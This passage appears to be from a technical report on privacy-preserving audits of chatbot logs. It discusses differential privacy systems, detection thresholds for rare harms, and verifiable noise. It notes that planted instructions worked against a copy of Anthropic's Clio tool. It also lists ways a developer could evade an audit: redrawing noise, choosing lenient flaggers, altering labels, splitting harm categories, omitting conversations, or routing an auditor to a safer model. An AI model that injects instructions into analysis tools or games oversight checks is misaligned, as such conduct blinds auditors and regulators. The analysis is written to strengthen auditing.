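Sampling is probably the best of these defenses. Stanford's conversations came from a 15-day period. If Claude had, hypothetically, ten million conversations a day, about one in 600 would have been in the sample. An attacker would then need to plant around 29,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a one in 600 chance of being included.

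Secret sampling gives a weak formal guarantee, with ε = 0 and δ = 1/600, whatever the software does with the sample. But this δ is so large that the guarantee would still hold if Anthropic published the whole sample word for word.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious actors already send chatbots huge numbers of automated conversations, citing one of Anthropic's own threat reports. They also argue that the pilot created a new kind of attacker, because outside researchers, or people they talk to, may know what a study will ask and roughly when it will happen. Anthropic considered a dishonest researcher and concluded that they could do little without access to the software or the conversations. It considered planted conversations separately, and only from people without inside knowledge. The combination of inside knowledge and planted conversations deserves its own test, although even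 a well-informed researcher couldn't control the random sample.

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic questioned whether it was feasible but accepted that such attacks pose a risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter restrictions on access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that filters will be enough and argue for formal guarantees like those of Urania, a differentially private alternative to Clio. Such a guarantee would hold even if the attacker had written every other conversation in the log.

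### What higher thresholds would cost

Anthropic hasn't said how far it will raise its minimums. The table shows how different minimums would affect an auditor, assuming each is a number of conversations.

| Suppression threshold | Rarest behavior expected to reach it in 250,000 conversations | Conversations needed to expect that many incidents at a rate of one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 million |
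| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 2,500 | 10 million |
| 500 | 1 in 500 | 50 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 100 million |

In a sample the size of the pilot's, a threshold of 200 would probably hide severe distortions of reality, which occur once in 1,300 conversations. A threshold of 1,000 would also hide severe vulnerability among users, which Sharma and colleagues found in about one in 300 conversations.

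A higher threshold makes sense for the problem that the Imperial team found, since a tool with thousands of users is hardly a secret. It is a much weaker defense against planted conversations, because if the threshold rises from 50 to 500, an attacker can use a program to plant ten times as many. An auditor would also need ten times as many incidents, which an honest auditor can't produce.

The auditor could ask for a larger sample to make up for this, but that would help the attacker too. If Anthropic had sampled 6.2 million of the hypothetical 150 million conversations, it would have included about one in 24. With the threshold still at 50, the attacker would need to plant only about 1,200 conversations, and the target's chance of being in the sample would rise from one in 600 to one in 24. But the fakes would be less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target, since this happened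 less often in the experiments with more conversations.

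## A formally private summary of chatbot use

Google Research's Urania system turns a log of conversations into short topic summaries, much as Anthropic Insights does, but with differential privacy from start to finish. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, suggest that such summaries could help a company find out whether people use its chatbot in ways that violate its safety policies, which an auditor would also want to know. In the published tests, however, Urania lost most of the topics in the log at its strictest privacy setting, even though its summaries still compared well with those of a system that had no privacy guarantee.

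### How Urania works

1. A language model summarizes each conversation. Another model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar conversations close together.
2. A differentially private version of k-means, a standard clustering method, finds the centers of groups of embeddings. It releases only the centers, because a list of which conversation belongs to which group would expose individual records.
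3. The software counts the conversations nearest to each center, adds noise to the counts, and skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a cutoff.
4. A model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. The software counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A language model writes a title and a short description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

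The clustering, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts each use part of the privacy budget. The number of clusters doesn't affect the total, because each conversation belongs to only one. Writing the summaries uses no budget, because the model that writes them is never given a conversation. Withholding the conversations also defeats the kind of planted instructions that worked against a copy of Clio, because those instructions could change at most five keywords.

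The noise can push an empty cluster past the size cutoff. The software then gives the cluster random keywords, and the language model summarizes conversations that never took place.

The keyword list also needs protection if it comes from the conversations, since it could contain someone's name. Urania builds the list using partition selection. The software selects a few words from each conversation and counts how many conversations each word was selected from. It then adds noise that never exceeds a limit τ to each count, and publishes a word only if its noisy count is above τ. A word from a single conversation can be published only if the noise takes its largest possible value, and τ is high enough to make the probability of this smaller than δ.

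With ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and five words per conversation, Liu and colleagues' formula gives τ = 66. A word then has to come from about 78 conversations to have a 95% chance of making the list. A word that comes from only ten has a chance of about five in a million. Partition selection can therefore discover words that nobody thought of in advance, but only if many conversations share them. A language model, instructed to favor common and representative words, then cuts the list to about 200.

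Suppose thirty conversations in the log are about making a nerve agent. "Nerve agent" would almost certainly not be on the list, so the model would have to choose something like "chemistry". The term could not appear in the summary, regardless of how the conversations were clustered.

An auditor could partly fix this by adding "nerve agent" to the list, which uses no budget if done before anyone looks at the data. The auditor could also ask for all the noisy keyword counts, because the software has already added noise to them all. Suppose the model reads every conversation in each cluster, and the keyword counts have a budget of ε = 1. With 300 clusters and a 5% chance of any false alarm, the auditor would have 95% power to detect about 52 nerve agent conversations, provided they were all in the same cluster.

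### How much budget the experiment used

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-1M-Chat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. For comparison, they wrote Simple-Clio, a simplified version of Clio, and treated its topics as the correct ones. Topic coverage is the share of those topics that Urania's summaries also captured.

Every run used ε = 1 for the cluster sizes and another 1 for the keyword list. Liu and colleagues varied the other two parts. They don't print the totals, but under basic composition the four parts simply add up:

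| Liu and colleagues' label | Clustering ε | Keyword count ε | Total ε | Clusters | Topic coverage | Comparisons won by Urania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | about 3,700 | 0.723 | 62% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | about 3,300 | 0.461 | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | – | 0.271 | 69% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | about 300 | 0.078 | 64% |

By textbook standards, even the "high privacy" setting is weak. Near and Darais put the limit for strong protection at around ε = 1. At ε = 5, the guarantee allows someone who is 50% sure that a conversation is in the log to become 99.3% sure. At ε = 17, one conversation can change the probability of a result by a factor of 24 million.

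Actual leakage may be far below these worst cases, but the evidence for this is weak. Liu and colleagues built small sets of about 100 invented conversations, included one sensitive medical conversation in half of the sets, and tested whether a detector could identify those sets from their summaries. They scored the detector by how often it ranked a set with the sensitive conversation above a set without it, where guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.53 against Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 against Simple-Clio. With 100 sets of each kind, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference could easily be chance. The attack also barely worked on Simple-Clio, which is unprotected, so its low score against Urania is little evidence that Urania prevents leakage.

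A budget of ε = 5 would be ample if the auditor knew what to look for. An auditor who used it all on one noisy count would detect a single incident with 97% power. If the auditor instead counted 1,000 kinds of harm with no overlapping labels, three incidents of any one kind would be enough. Urania has to use its budget to find the topics, and at ε = 5 it recovered fewer than one in twelve of them.

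Most of the loss seems to come from the clustering. Liu and colleagues report that with a smaller budget the algorithm produces fewer centers and places many of them poorly, so some get no conversations. Centers for small groups are especially hard to place. Each center is the average of its group's embeddings, and hiding one conversation requires adding about the same amount of noise to the sum of those embeddings whether the group has 30 conversations or 30,000. The sum is then divided by the group's size, which makes the noise in the center about a thousand times smaller for the larger group.

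When the total privacy budget fell from 17 to 14, Urania produced 11% fewer summaries, but its topic coverage dropped by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation.

### Why the quality scores stayed high

A language model read a conversation and two summaries of it, one from Urania and one from Simple-Clio, and chose the better summary. It preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases, depending on the settings and the keyword list. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, call this surprising and suggest that relying on common keywords makes the summaries more concise and focused.

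For an auditor, the paper's most important result is that the judge's preference hardly changed while 92% of the topics disappeared. Liu and colleagues drew the conversations at random, so common topics dominated the score. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a thousand comparisons have about a 1% chance of including it. A system could therefore omit every rare harm in the log without visibly changing its average score.

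Another of their measures has a similar limitation. For each Urania summary, they found the most similar Simple-Clio summary and averaged the similarities, so a topic that vanished from Urania's summaries could not lower the average. The average was 0.750 at a total ε of 17 and 0.774 at 5, which means it was higher in the setting that lost the most.

A summary could win a comparison and still be poor. When the model scored each summary separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4. In one example, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. Simple-Clio filed the conversation under Russian language support, and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

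Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) used a better test in *SHIP*. They had a model answer broad questions about a log using only the released summaries, then checked its statements against the true findings. On synthetic chats at ε = 1, 65.3% of the statements based on Urania's output were correct, but they covered only 17.7% of the true findings.

### A test with planted harms

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation can't show which topics were lost. Researchers could test this by planting conversations about harmful topics in the log. They would invent twenty dangerous topics that don't already occur there and write varied conversations about each. Four topics could be planted at each of five sizes, for example 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 conversations. After each run, people who didn't know what had been planted would read the summaries and list every danger they noticed. Runs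 on the original log would give the false alarm rate.

Fifty runs would provide 200 trials at each size, enough for a rough estimate of the minimum detectable count. The researchers should also record the stage at which each harm was lost. It might never get its own cluster, its cluster might fall below the cutoff, its keyword might be missing from the list, or the summary might be too vague to recognize. An auditor could add a missing keyword without increasing the privacy budget, but fixing a missing cluster would require a larger budget or a different method.

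*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running Urania on about a million short texts costs around $40. A hundred runs would cost about $4,000, or less if the researchers reused the conversation summaries.

Razeghi (2026) has already done a simpler version of this experiment with a different system, DP-SPIN, in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*. DP-SPIN measures a fixed list of concepts and reports the ten that seem most common. Razeghi added a concept to the list and planted records that expressed it. DP-SPIN rarely reported the concept when there were few planted records, and reported it more often as their number grew. Even when the concept made the top ten, the language model sometimes left it out of the written summary. Because DP-SPIN reports only ten concepts, it would leave out most rare harms even without noise.

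### Conversations and users

Urania's privacy guarantee applies to individual conversations rather than to users. In the "high privacy" setting, where ε is 5, group privacy gives someone with twenty conversations in the log an ε of 20 × 5 = 100, which is no meaningful protection. Liu and colleagues leave user-level privacy to future work. Razeghi points out that Urania can't offer a fixed limit per user, because one person's conversations can affect both the clustering and the statistics of many clusters.

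DP-SPIN can offer a user-level privacy guarantee because it caps each user's total contribution before adding noise. Razeghi tested it on Amazon and Yelp reviews, where it still captured most of the common themes. An auditor looking for one persistent offender would prefer Urania's weaker guarantee.

### Newer systems

Cohen and colleagues, also at Google, designed CALLIOPE to avoid private clustering. It selects common keywords with partition selection, then uses a language model to propose topics from them and sort the conversations into those topics. It then repeats the process within each topic. In tests on six public datasets, Urania's quality fell rapidly at small ε, while CALLIOPE's fell more gradually.

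That helps with studying common uses, but it could mislead an auditor. If no keyword passes the threshold, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge, so a list based on no data can still look sensible. The model is also instructed to focus on the largest groups and accept that a few unusual keywords won't fit. With Liu and colleagues' formula, a budget of ε = 0.1 for keywords would raise τ from 66 to 541, even before dividing the budget between levels.

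SHIP, the system Chen and colleagues propose, deals with missing categories. It starts from the analyst's questions, discovers common categories privately, and uses a language model to add plausible ones it didn't find in the data. On WildChat, its answers covered 84% to 89% of the true findings. Chen and colleagues warn that this result may favor SHIP because their reference answers use the same three-level structure. This approach is useful to an auditor because a category can be on the list even if few conversations mention it.

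Google has also used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Gemini. It reports a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, less than a hundredth of the value in the "high privacy" experiment.

Random sampling helps explain how ε can be so low. If the sample contained one in 1,000 eligible conversations, for example, an overall guarantee of ε = 0.04 would allow ε = 3.7 on the sample itself. The study also dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, so at that sampling rate a use would need to occur about 50,000 times before anyone could expect to see it. No method could have detected very rare uses reliably, because at ε = 0.04 any test needs about 115 incidents for 95% power at a 5% false alarm rate.

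This was a study of popular uses, not an audit. Tucker-Ray and colleagues removed conversations that fitted none of their categories, and kept recreational clusters only if they matched trends already reported elsewhere, such as in the press. An auditor would want to look at what they removed. The researchers also say they may have missed some uses entirely, and that they couldn't check the software's classifications by reading conversations.

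A related system could reduce the need to trust the developer. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a language model that runs inside protected hardware and answers preset questions about each conversation. The hardware releases only differentially private totals. Outsiders can inspect what processing the hardware allows, but they would still need another way to check that the developer had supplied the whole log.

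### Hiding rare events on purpose

Urania loses rare topics as a side effect, but the system proposed in *AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) hides them deliberately. It is meant to stop outsiders from using a language model's logs to copy the model or extract sensitive knowledge, and Gaikwad considers rare events the most revealing. The system adds local noise to common events so that analysts can still estimate their frequencies, and it releases no separate figures for events rarer than a set threshold.

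Gaikwad tested this in a small simulation with 1,000 users and a threshold of 1%. Common categories remained measurable, and even 100 repeated queries revealed nothing useful about the rare ones. The mathematical guarantee for rare events is much weaker than this suggests. Gaikwad's formula limits an attacker's chance of telling one rare event from another to

exp(−2n(α − μ)²)

where n is the number of samples, α is the threshold and μ is the event's true frequency. With the simulation's values of 1,000, 1% and 0.25%, the limit is 89%. In practice the protection comes from withholding the figures, as with any suppression threshold.

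A 1% threshold would hide nearly every behavior worth looking for in an audit. In a service with ten million conversations a day, a behavior could occur almost 100,000 times daily and still count as rare. Even so, a developer might have a legitimate commercial reason to adopt such a system, since it is meant to make models harder to copy.

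## A developer that knows where the audit is weak

A developer that knows which harms the auditor can barely detect can take advantage of the privacy budget without tampering with any data. It can put less effort into preventing those harms and more into preventing the ones the auditor can detect easily. Burnat and Davidson model this as a game. The auditor first announces how it will split its privacy budget, and its capacity to follow up on results, among several categories of harm. The developer then decides how much effort to put into preventing each one.

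### The model

| Symbol | Meaning for category j | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| h_j | Harm if the developer does nothing | Nobody |
| w_j | How much one unit of this harm matters | Auditor |
| ε_j | Privacy budget for the category (all of them add up to at most ε_tot) | Auditor |
| π_j | Share of the follow-up capacity (the shares add up to 1) | Auditor |
| α_j(ε_j) | Informativeness, which rises from 0 towards 1 as ε_j grows | Follows from ε_j |
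| m_j | Mitigation, the effort put into preventing the harm | Developer |
| c_j(m_j) | Cost of that effort (the total cost is at most B) | Follows from m_j |
| g_j(h_j, m_j) | Harm that remains | Follows from h_j and m_j |

The product v_j = π_j · α_j(ε_j) measures how visible category j is to the auditor. The developer chooses its mitigation to minimize

Σ v_j · g_j(h_j, m_j) + Σ c_j(m_j)

The first sum is the harm the audit exposes, and the second is the cost of prevention. The weights w_j don't appear because this developer cares only about harm the auditor can see. Without an audit, the developer would do no mitigation. Real companies also worry about lawsuits and journalists, so the model is pessimistic in this respect.

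Burnat and Davidson assume that mitigation has diminishing returns and rising costs, which gives the developer exactly one best choice. In every category where it does anything, it increases its effort until

v_j · |∂g_j/∂m_j| = (1 + λ) · c_j′(m_j)

The left side is the exposure that a little more effort would remove, and the right side is the cost of that effort. The term λ is zero unless the developer has used up its mitigation budget B. Greater visibility raises the left side, so the developer works harder on the categories the auditor sees best.

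The auditor, who moves first and anticipates all this, tries to minimize the observability gap:

B_w = Σ w_j · (1 − v_j) · g_j(h_j, m_j)

B_w is an amount of weighted harm, not the probability that the audit misses a harm, so it can be larger than 1, and doubling all the weights doubles it. Similarly, 1 − v_j is not the chance of missing an incident, because π_j is a share of capacity and α_j is a rescaled score. The July 2026 version of the paper says B_w is "not literally" undetected harm. B_w works best as a score for comparing different ways of running the same audit.

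### An example with three categories

Burnat and Davidson work through an example with three equally common harms (h_j = 1). The first harm matters three times as much as each of the other two. The total privacy budget is 3, and the mitigation budget is 1.5. They set α_j = 1 − e^(−ε_j), g_j = e^(−m_j) and c_j = m_j²/2.

Under an equal split, each category gets ε_j = 1 and a third of the follow-up capacity. Its informativeness is 0.632, so its visibility is 0.211. The developer's condition becomes m = 0.211 · e^(−m), which gives m = 0.177 and leaves 0.838 of the harm. The gap is then

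B_w = (3 + 1 + 1) · (1 − 0.211) · 0.838 ≈ 3.308

A split that accounts for the weights gives the first category ε = 2.4 and 60% of the follow-up capacity, and each of the others ε = 0.3 and 20%. This lowers B_w by 17%, to about 2.742. The last column of the table applies the same formulas to a more extreme split, which Burnat and Davidson don't discuss.

| | Equal split | Split by importance | Everything on the first category |
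|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the first category | 0.211 | 0.546 | 0.950 |
| Visibility of each other category | 0.211 | 0.052 | 0 |
| Mitigation in the first category | 0.177 | 0.375 | 0.549 |
| Mitigation in each other category | 0.177 | 0.049 | 0 |
| Remaining harm in the first category | 0.838 | 0.687 | 0.578 |
| Remaining harm in each other category | 0.838 | 0.952 | 1 |
| Total remaining harm, weighted | 4.191 | 3.966 | 3.733 |
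| B_w | 3.308 | 2.742 | 2.086 |

Most of the improvement in B_w from 3.308 to 2.742 comes from the auditor testing more closely for the harm that matters most, and has little to do with the developer's strategy. If the developer had kept its mitigation at 0.177 everywhere, the second split would still have given a B_w of 2.732. Weighted harm falls by only 5%, and unweighted total harm rises slightly.

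The extreme split has the lowest B_w of the three, although it leaves two categories with no audit and no mitigation. An auditor who followed the model strictly might therefore abandon whole categories. That is reasonable if the only goal is to minimize B_w, but a regulator with a legal duty to check every category would have to add a minimum budget for each.

### What the theorem proves

In the example the developer spends less than 5% of its mitigation budget, so effort on one category takes nothing away from another. Burnat and Davidson's main theorem is about a developer that does face this trade-off. It compares a strategic developer with one that ignores the audit, for instance by mitigating in proportion to harm. In the two-category case, these are the main conditions:

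- Both categories have some harm and some weight, and the strategic developer puts some effort into each.
- One category is more visible than the other and ends up with less harm.
- The less visible category has the greater weight.
- Both developers use up the same mitigation budget.

By the theorem, B_w is then strictly larger with the strategic developer. For example, when the two categories start with equal harm and respond equally well to mitigation, a developer that ignores the audit splits its money evenly between them. The strategic developer moves some of that money to the visible category, where it prevents less harm than it would have in the other because of diminishing returns. The harm this adds is also less visible and more important than the harm it removes, so B_w rises.

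For example, suppose an equal split of the audit gives two categories visibilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the second has three times the weight of the first. Harm and costs follow the same formulas, but the mitigation budget is only 0.02. Splitting this budget evenly leaves 0.868 of the harm in each category. The strategic developer leaves 0.825 in the first and 0.946 in the second, which raises B_w from 2.86 to 3.05.

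The May 2026 version stated the theorem too broadly, for any number of categories and any comparison developer that ignored the audit and used its whole budget. It fails, for example, when the visibilities are 0.26 and 0.25, the second category has 1% more weight, and the comparison developer spends its whole budget on the category with the greatest weight. The strategic developer splits its budget almost evenly, which is much more sensible, and its B_w is 1.30, compared with 1.36 for the comparison developer. Burnat and Davidson had found no exception in 1,600 simulated cases, but they had tested only developers that mitigated in proportion to harm or weighted harm.

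The July version makes narrower claims. It states the theorem for two categories and no longer describes B_w as the harm an audit fails to detect. The May version began by saying that regulatory audits of AI "increasingly rely on" differential privacy, but the July version calls such audits prospective. The July version still shows that uneven visibility can give a developer a reason to neglect an important harm.

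### Finding a better split

Burnat and Davidson use a counterexample to show that giving each category a budget in proportion to its harm isn't generally the best choice. In it, two categories have equal harm and equal weight, but informativeness rises twice as fast with ε in the first, so α₁ = 1 − e^(−2ε₁) and α₂ = 1 − e^(−ε₂). If the total budget is 2, the proportional rule gives each category ε = 1 and half of the follow-up capacity.

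Solving the model numerically shows that the second category should get more of the privacy budget, not the first as the May version claims. If the mitigation budget is large enough not to matter, the best split is about 0.9 for the first category and 1.1 for the second, with 56% of the follow-up capacity going to the first. At ε = 1 the first category has already reached 86% of its maximum informativeness, so extra budget helps more in the second. The proportional rule is therefore not optimal, but it comes close here, with a B_w of 0.948 compared with 0.941 under the best split.

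For larger problems, Burnat and Davidson propose an algorithm called Strategic Private Audit Design, or SPAD:

1. Start with any split that stays within the privacy budget.
2. Calculate how the developer would respond to it, and the resulting B_w.
3. Change each ε_j and π_j slightly, recalculate the developer's response each time, and note how B_w changes.
4. Move the split in the direction that lowers B_w fastest, and adjust it if it exceeds the budget.
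5. Repeat until B_w stops improving, then start again from other random splits and keep the best result.

The restarts are necessary because the algorithm can get stuck on a split that is only better than its near neighbors.

The simulated audits of SPAD had five or ten categories, and informativeness rose at a different random rate in each. With equal weights and a total ε of at least 0.5, SPAD lowered B_w by 5% to 14% compared with an equal split. With unequal weights, the reduction was 20% to 44%. Much of that came from taking the weights into account, since SPAD's advantage over a split proportional to the weights was 13% to 20%. At a total ε of 0.1, no method could lower B_w much.

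Burnat and Davidson attribute the 13% to 20% gain to anticipating the developer's strategy. But the simple split also ignores how quickly informativeness rises in each category, so part of the gain could come from correcting that. A better comparison would be an auditor that optimizes its split while assuming the developer won't react. The three-category example suggests such an auditor might do nearly as well as one that anticipates the developer's strategy.

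SPAD also requires the developer's costs, its mitigation budget and the harm in each category as inputs before the audit begins. A regulator rarely knows any of these. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge this and recommend that future work look for simpler rules.

### Why rare harms don't fit the model

In the model, α_j depends on the privacy budget but not on how much harm remains. Burnat and Davidson calculate it at a fixed reference level of harm and don't adjust it as the developer mitigates. This is a serious distortion for rare harms, because a noisy count has less statistical power as incidents become rarer.

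At ε = 0.1, preventing half of 46 incidents cuts the test's power from 95% to 50%. The table shows the developer's expected exposure, which is the number of incidents times the chance of an alarm, first with power fixed at 95%, as in the model, and then with the test's actual power.

| Incidents that remain | Actual power | Exposure with power fixed at 95% | Exposure with actual power |
|---|---|---|---|
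| 46 | 95% | 43.7 | 43.7 |
| 35 | 85% | 33.3 | 29.7 |
| 23 | 50% | 21.9 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 13.6% | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 8.2% | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 5.5% | 1.0 | 0.06 |

With fixed power, preventing one more incident always reduces exposure by 0.95. With actual power, it reduces exposure by about 1.65 when 23 incidents remain, by 0.27 when ten remain, and by 0.05 near zero. Assuming fixed power therefore understates the developer's reason to get below the alarm threshold and greatly overstates its reason to keep preventing incidents after that. A developer that responded only to the audit might cut nerve agent incidents from 46 to ten and then stop, since the last ten are probably the hardest to prevent.

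The developer may also no longer have a single best response. As effort increases, exposure falls slowly at first, then quickly near the threshold, then slowly again, so the developer can face a choice between a large effort and almost none. A small change in the privacy budget could then make a developer switch from one to the other, and SPAD, which works by small steps, might not predict the switch.

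Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that fixing α_j is a simplification that changes the numbers. In their simulations, the remaining harm typically differed from the reference level by about 100%. They expect the qualitative conclusion to hold, which seems right for the claim that developers will favor visible categories. The percentages for SPAD are much less secure, and they are not reliable for harms that occur a few dozen times.

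Nobody has tested whether real developers respond to a privacy budget in this way. Burnat and Davidson leave the question to later work, and it would be hard to study before such audits exist. A developer would need to know its own incident counts and how the auditor splits the budget, and it would need staff willing to plan around them. The auditor can keep the split secret until the audit is over, so that the developer has to guess where the audit is weak. Users need to know the total ε to judge their protection, but the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on publishing the split.

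### Cheating outside the model

The model's developer adjusts its safety work but otherwise follows the rules, and doesn't tamper with the noise, the labels or the log. A less scrupulous developer would have easier options than redirecting its safety budget.

If the developer adds the noise itself, it can keep redrawing until it gets a result it likes. With 46 incidents at ε = 0.1, a single draw falls below the alarm threshold 5% of the time. With 14 attempts, the chance of at least one such draw is 51%, and with 45 it is 90%. The auditor sees one plausible number and has no true count to compare it with. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, describe this as using randomness as a smokescreen, because the developer can blame any discrepancy on the noise, and revealing the noise to prove otherwise would destroy the privacy it provides.

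A developer that chooses the flagging software can do the same thing with less risk. It could build twenty versions that all look reasonable and pick the one that finds the fewest incidents. If that version misses half of the 46 incidents, the power again falls to 50%. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) examines a similar trick, where a company picks a flattering model from many candidates. Rerunning the company's code on its data doesn't reveal the trick, since the chosen model did come from that code. The paper's remedy is for the company to register its selection procedure in advance and let auditors check the code and data against it. Letting the auditor choose the flagging software would be simpler.

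Rarity makes tampering with labels easier too. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) studies companies that change their model's answers to pass a fairness test. According to its bound, the minimum number of answers they must change shrinks in proportion to the size of the smallest group in the test. In a log of 46 million conversations with 46 incidents, a developer could halve the incident count by changing 23 labels. An auditor who checked 10,000 labels at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding any of them.

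A developer can also manipulate the audit through its definitions of harm. Suppose the log contains 100 conversations about chemical weapons. At ε = 0.1, a single count would trigger the alarm more than 99.9% of the time. If the developer divides the topic into ten subcategories with ten incidents each, every separate count has only 13.6% power. An auditor who notices can add the ten noisy counts, but their combined noise limits the power to about 72%. The developer can also put chemical weapons into a broad category with 10,000 mild violations. That count already varies by about 100 by chance, so another 46 incidents would not stand out.

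The simplest way to exploit a weak audit is to leave conversations out of the log. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company that controls the sample can make an unfair system look fair while the sample still appears representative. It advises auditors to keep access to the full dataset, combine several statistical tests and, above all, require large samples. This is good advice for fairness audits, where the problem affects a large part of the data, but it wouldn't reveal a few dozen missing conversations. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes another possible check, in which auditors collect a private dataset that the company has never seen and use it to spot manipulated answers.

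A developer could also argue for a smaller ε and sound responsible, since going from 0.1 to 0.01 gives users stronger protection. But that change also raises the minimum detectable count from 46 to about 460. The developer could also publish its own differentially private statistics from the same log, which would use up part of the total budget before the auditor ran any queries. An audit agreement can prevent both by reserving a budget for the auditor and choosing ε based on the number of incidents the audit must be able to detect. If the regulator wants to detect 20 incidents of one kind with 95% power, the count needs an ε of at least 0.23. The parties can then debate whether that much privacy loss is acceptable, knowing how a smaller ε would affect detection.

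### Proving that the noise is honest

Burnat and Davidson's model assumes that the noise is generated correctly. Verifiable differential privacy can enforce this even when the developer adds the noise. The developer publishes a noisy count with a cryptographic proof that the noise came from the right distribution, and the proof reveals nothing about how large the noise was.

Biswas and Cormode's method uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Nobody else can see what is inside, and the person who sealed an envelope can't change its contents. These particular envelopes also allow anyone to add up the contents without opening them. With a single developer and an auditor, the method has the following steps:

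1. The auditor starts with a sealed 0 or 1 for each conversation, where 1 means an incident.
2. The developer picks a long list of secret bits, seals each one, and proves that each envelope contains either 0 or 1.
3. The developer and the auditor together flip a public coin for each bit. Each of them seals a random number before either reveals one, so neither can control the result.
4. Where the coin shows 1, the developer flips its secret bit. Where it shows 0, the bit stays the same.
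5. The developer adds up the resulting bits, uses their total as the noise, and publishes the noisy count.
6. The auditor makes the same flips on the sealed envelopes and checks that their combined contents match the published number.

Because the developer chose its secret bits before seeing the coins, it can't steer the noise. The auditor never sees those bits, so it can't work out what the noise was. The developer can also no longer redraw until the answer looks good, since every draw needs the auditor's participation.

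This method produces noise from coin flips rather than Laplace noise, and for rare harms the difference is expensive. Biswas and Cormode's formula for the number of coins is

n = 100 · ln(2/δ)/ε²

At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the formula requires about 214,000 coins, whose total has a standard deviation of about 231. An auditor would then need around 760 incidents for 95% power, compared with 46 under Laplace noise. The formula is conservative, and a more exact analysis would allow less noise, though still more than the Laplace method. At the time, Biswas and Cormode wrote that it was "far from clear" how to make verifiable Laplace noise.

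Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, have since done this for a whole-number version of Laplace noise. Their proofs are also between 50 and about 4,000,000 times faster to produce than those of the coin-flip method, with the largest gains at small ε. Biswas and Cormode's computation took roughly 19 seconds for a million records at ε around 1, but Sun and He report that the coin-flip method takes more than 30 minutes at ε = 0.001. A regulator could wait half an hour for one question, though perhaps not for each of 1,000 categories.

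All such proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. Biswas and Cormode prove that this is unavoidable, because no method can be secure against both a developer trying to cheat and an auditor trying to break the privacy protection if both have unlimited computing power.

Users also benefit from these proofs, because a bad implementation can compromise their privacy without anyone noticing. According to Sun and He, someone who compromises a differential privacy library can insert a backdoor that greatly increases the privacy loss while the output still looks normal to outsiders. Several systems were built mainly to rule out such failures. *PAC to the Future* (2026) describes one, Confidential-DPproof, which proves a privacy guarantee without revealing the training data or the model. But an auditor needs more than proof of privacy, because a useless answer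 can also be private.

According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), the auditor can check whether the developer respected the stated noise distribution, sensitivity bound and privacy budget. Sun and He distinguish three things a system might verify: the random noise, the other calculations, and the authenticity of the data. Authenticity is the hardest to verify in a chatbot audit. Biswas and Cormode note that when one party holds all the data in readable form, it decides what to include. A developer could delete 46 conversations, follow every later step correctly, and still produce a valid proof of a misleading count.

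Their solution has the people who supply the data seal and publish their own entries, so that nobody can quietly drop them. This works for a survey in which each person reports a yes or no, but it suits a search for misuse badly, because the person who extracted the nerve agent recipe would have to report it. That person could report a false 0 and still pass, since the proof shows only that each entry is a 0 or a 1.

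The developer could instead seal every conversation when it takes place, before anyone knows what the auditor will ask, so that it couldn't delete or edit an awkward one later. A further proof could show that the agreed flagger had produced each label from the sealed text. Running a large language model inside such a proof would take far more computation than adding noise, and the proof wouldn't show that the flagger worked well. The developer could also leave some conversations unsealed. Users who got receipts could check that their own conversations had been sealed, but those who had misused the chatbot would have little reason to report a missing one.

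## Testing the model with the auditor's own prompts

An auditor who doesn't trust the log can instead write prompts, send them to the chatbot and read the answers. This test doesn't use the log, so adding or removing a user's conversation can't change the probability of any answer. For the users in the log, the audit satisfies ε = 0 and δ = 0 however many prompts the auditor sends. This doesn't hold if the developer trained the model on those conversations, because its answers might repeat them.

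The auditor also sees every answer without noise, so a single working recipe for a nerve agent proves that the model can produce one. Deleting conversations from the log no longer helps the developer, but the developer could still recognize the auditor's account and route it to a safer model.

The number of answers and the choice of prompts limit what the audit can detect. By the rule of three, 520 clean answers, one for each prompt in the AdvBench benchmark, rule out rates above about 0.57%. These answers should change an auditor's view of rarer harms only slightly. Suppose the true rate is either one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and the auditor considers both equally likely. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the clean answers should lower the auditor's probability for the higher rate from 50% to only 44%.

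A skilled attack can provide much more evidence per attempt than a benchmark question. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, so a single failed attempt provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark answers. For a real attack, the auditor would have to estimate those two percentages.

### One prompt, many answers

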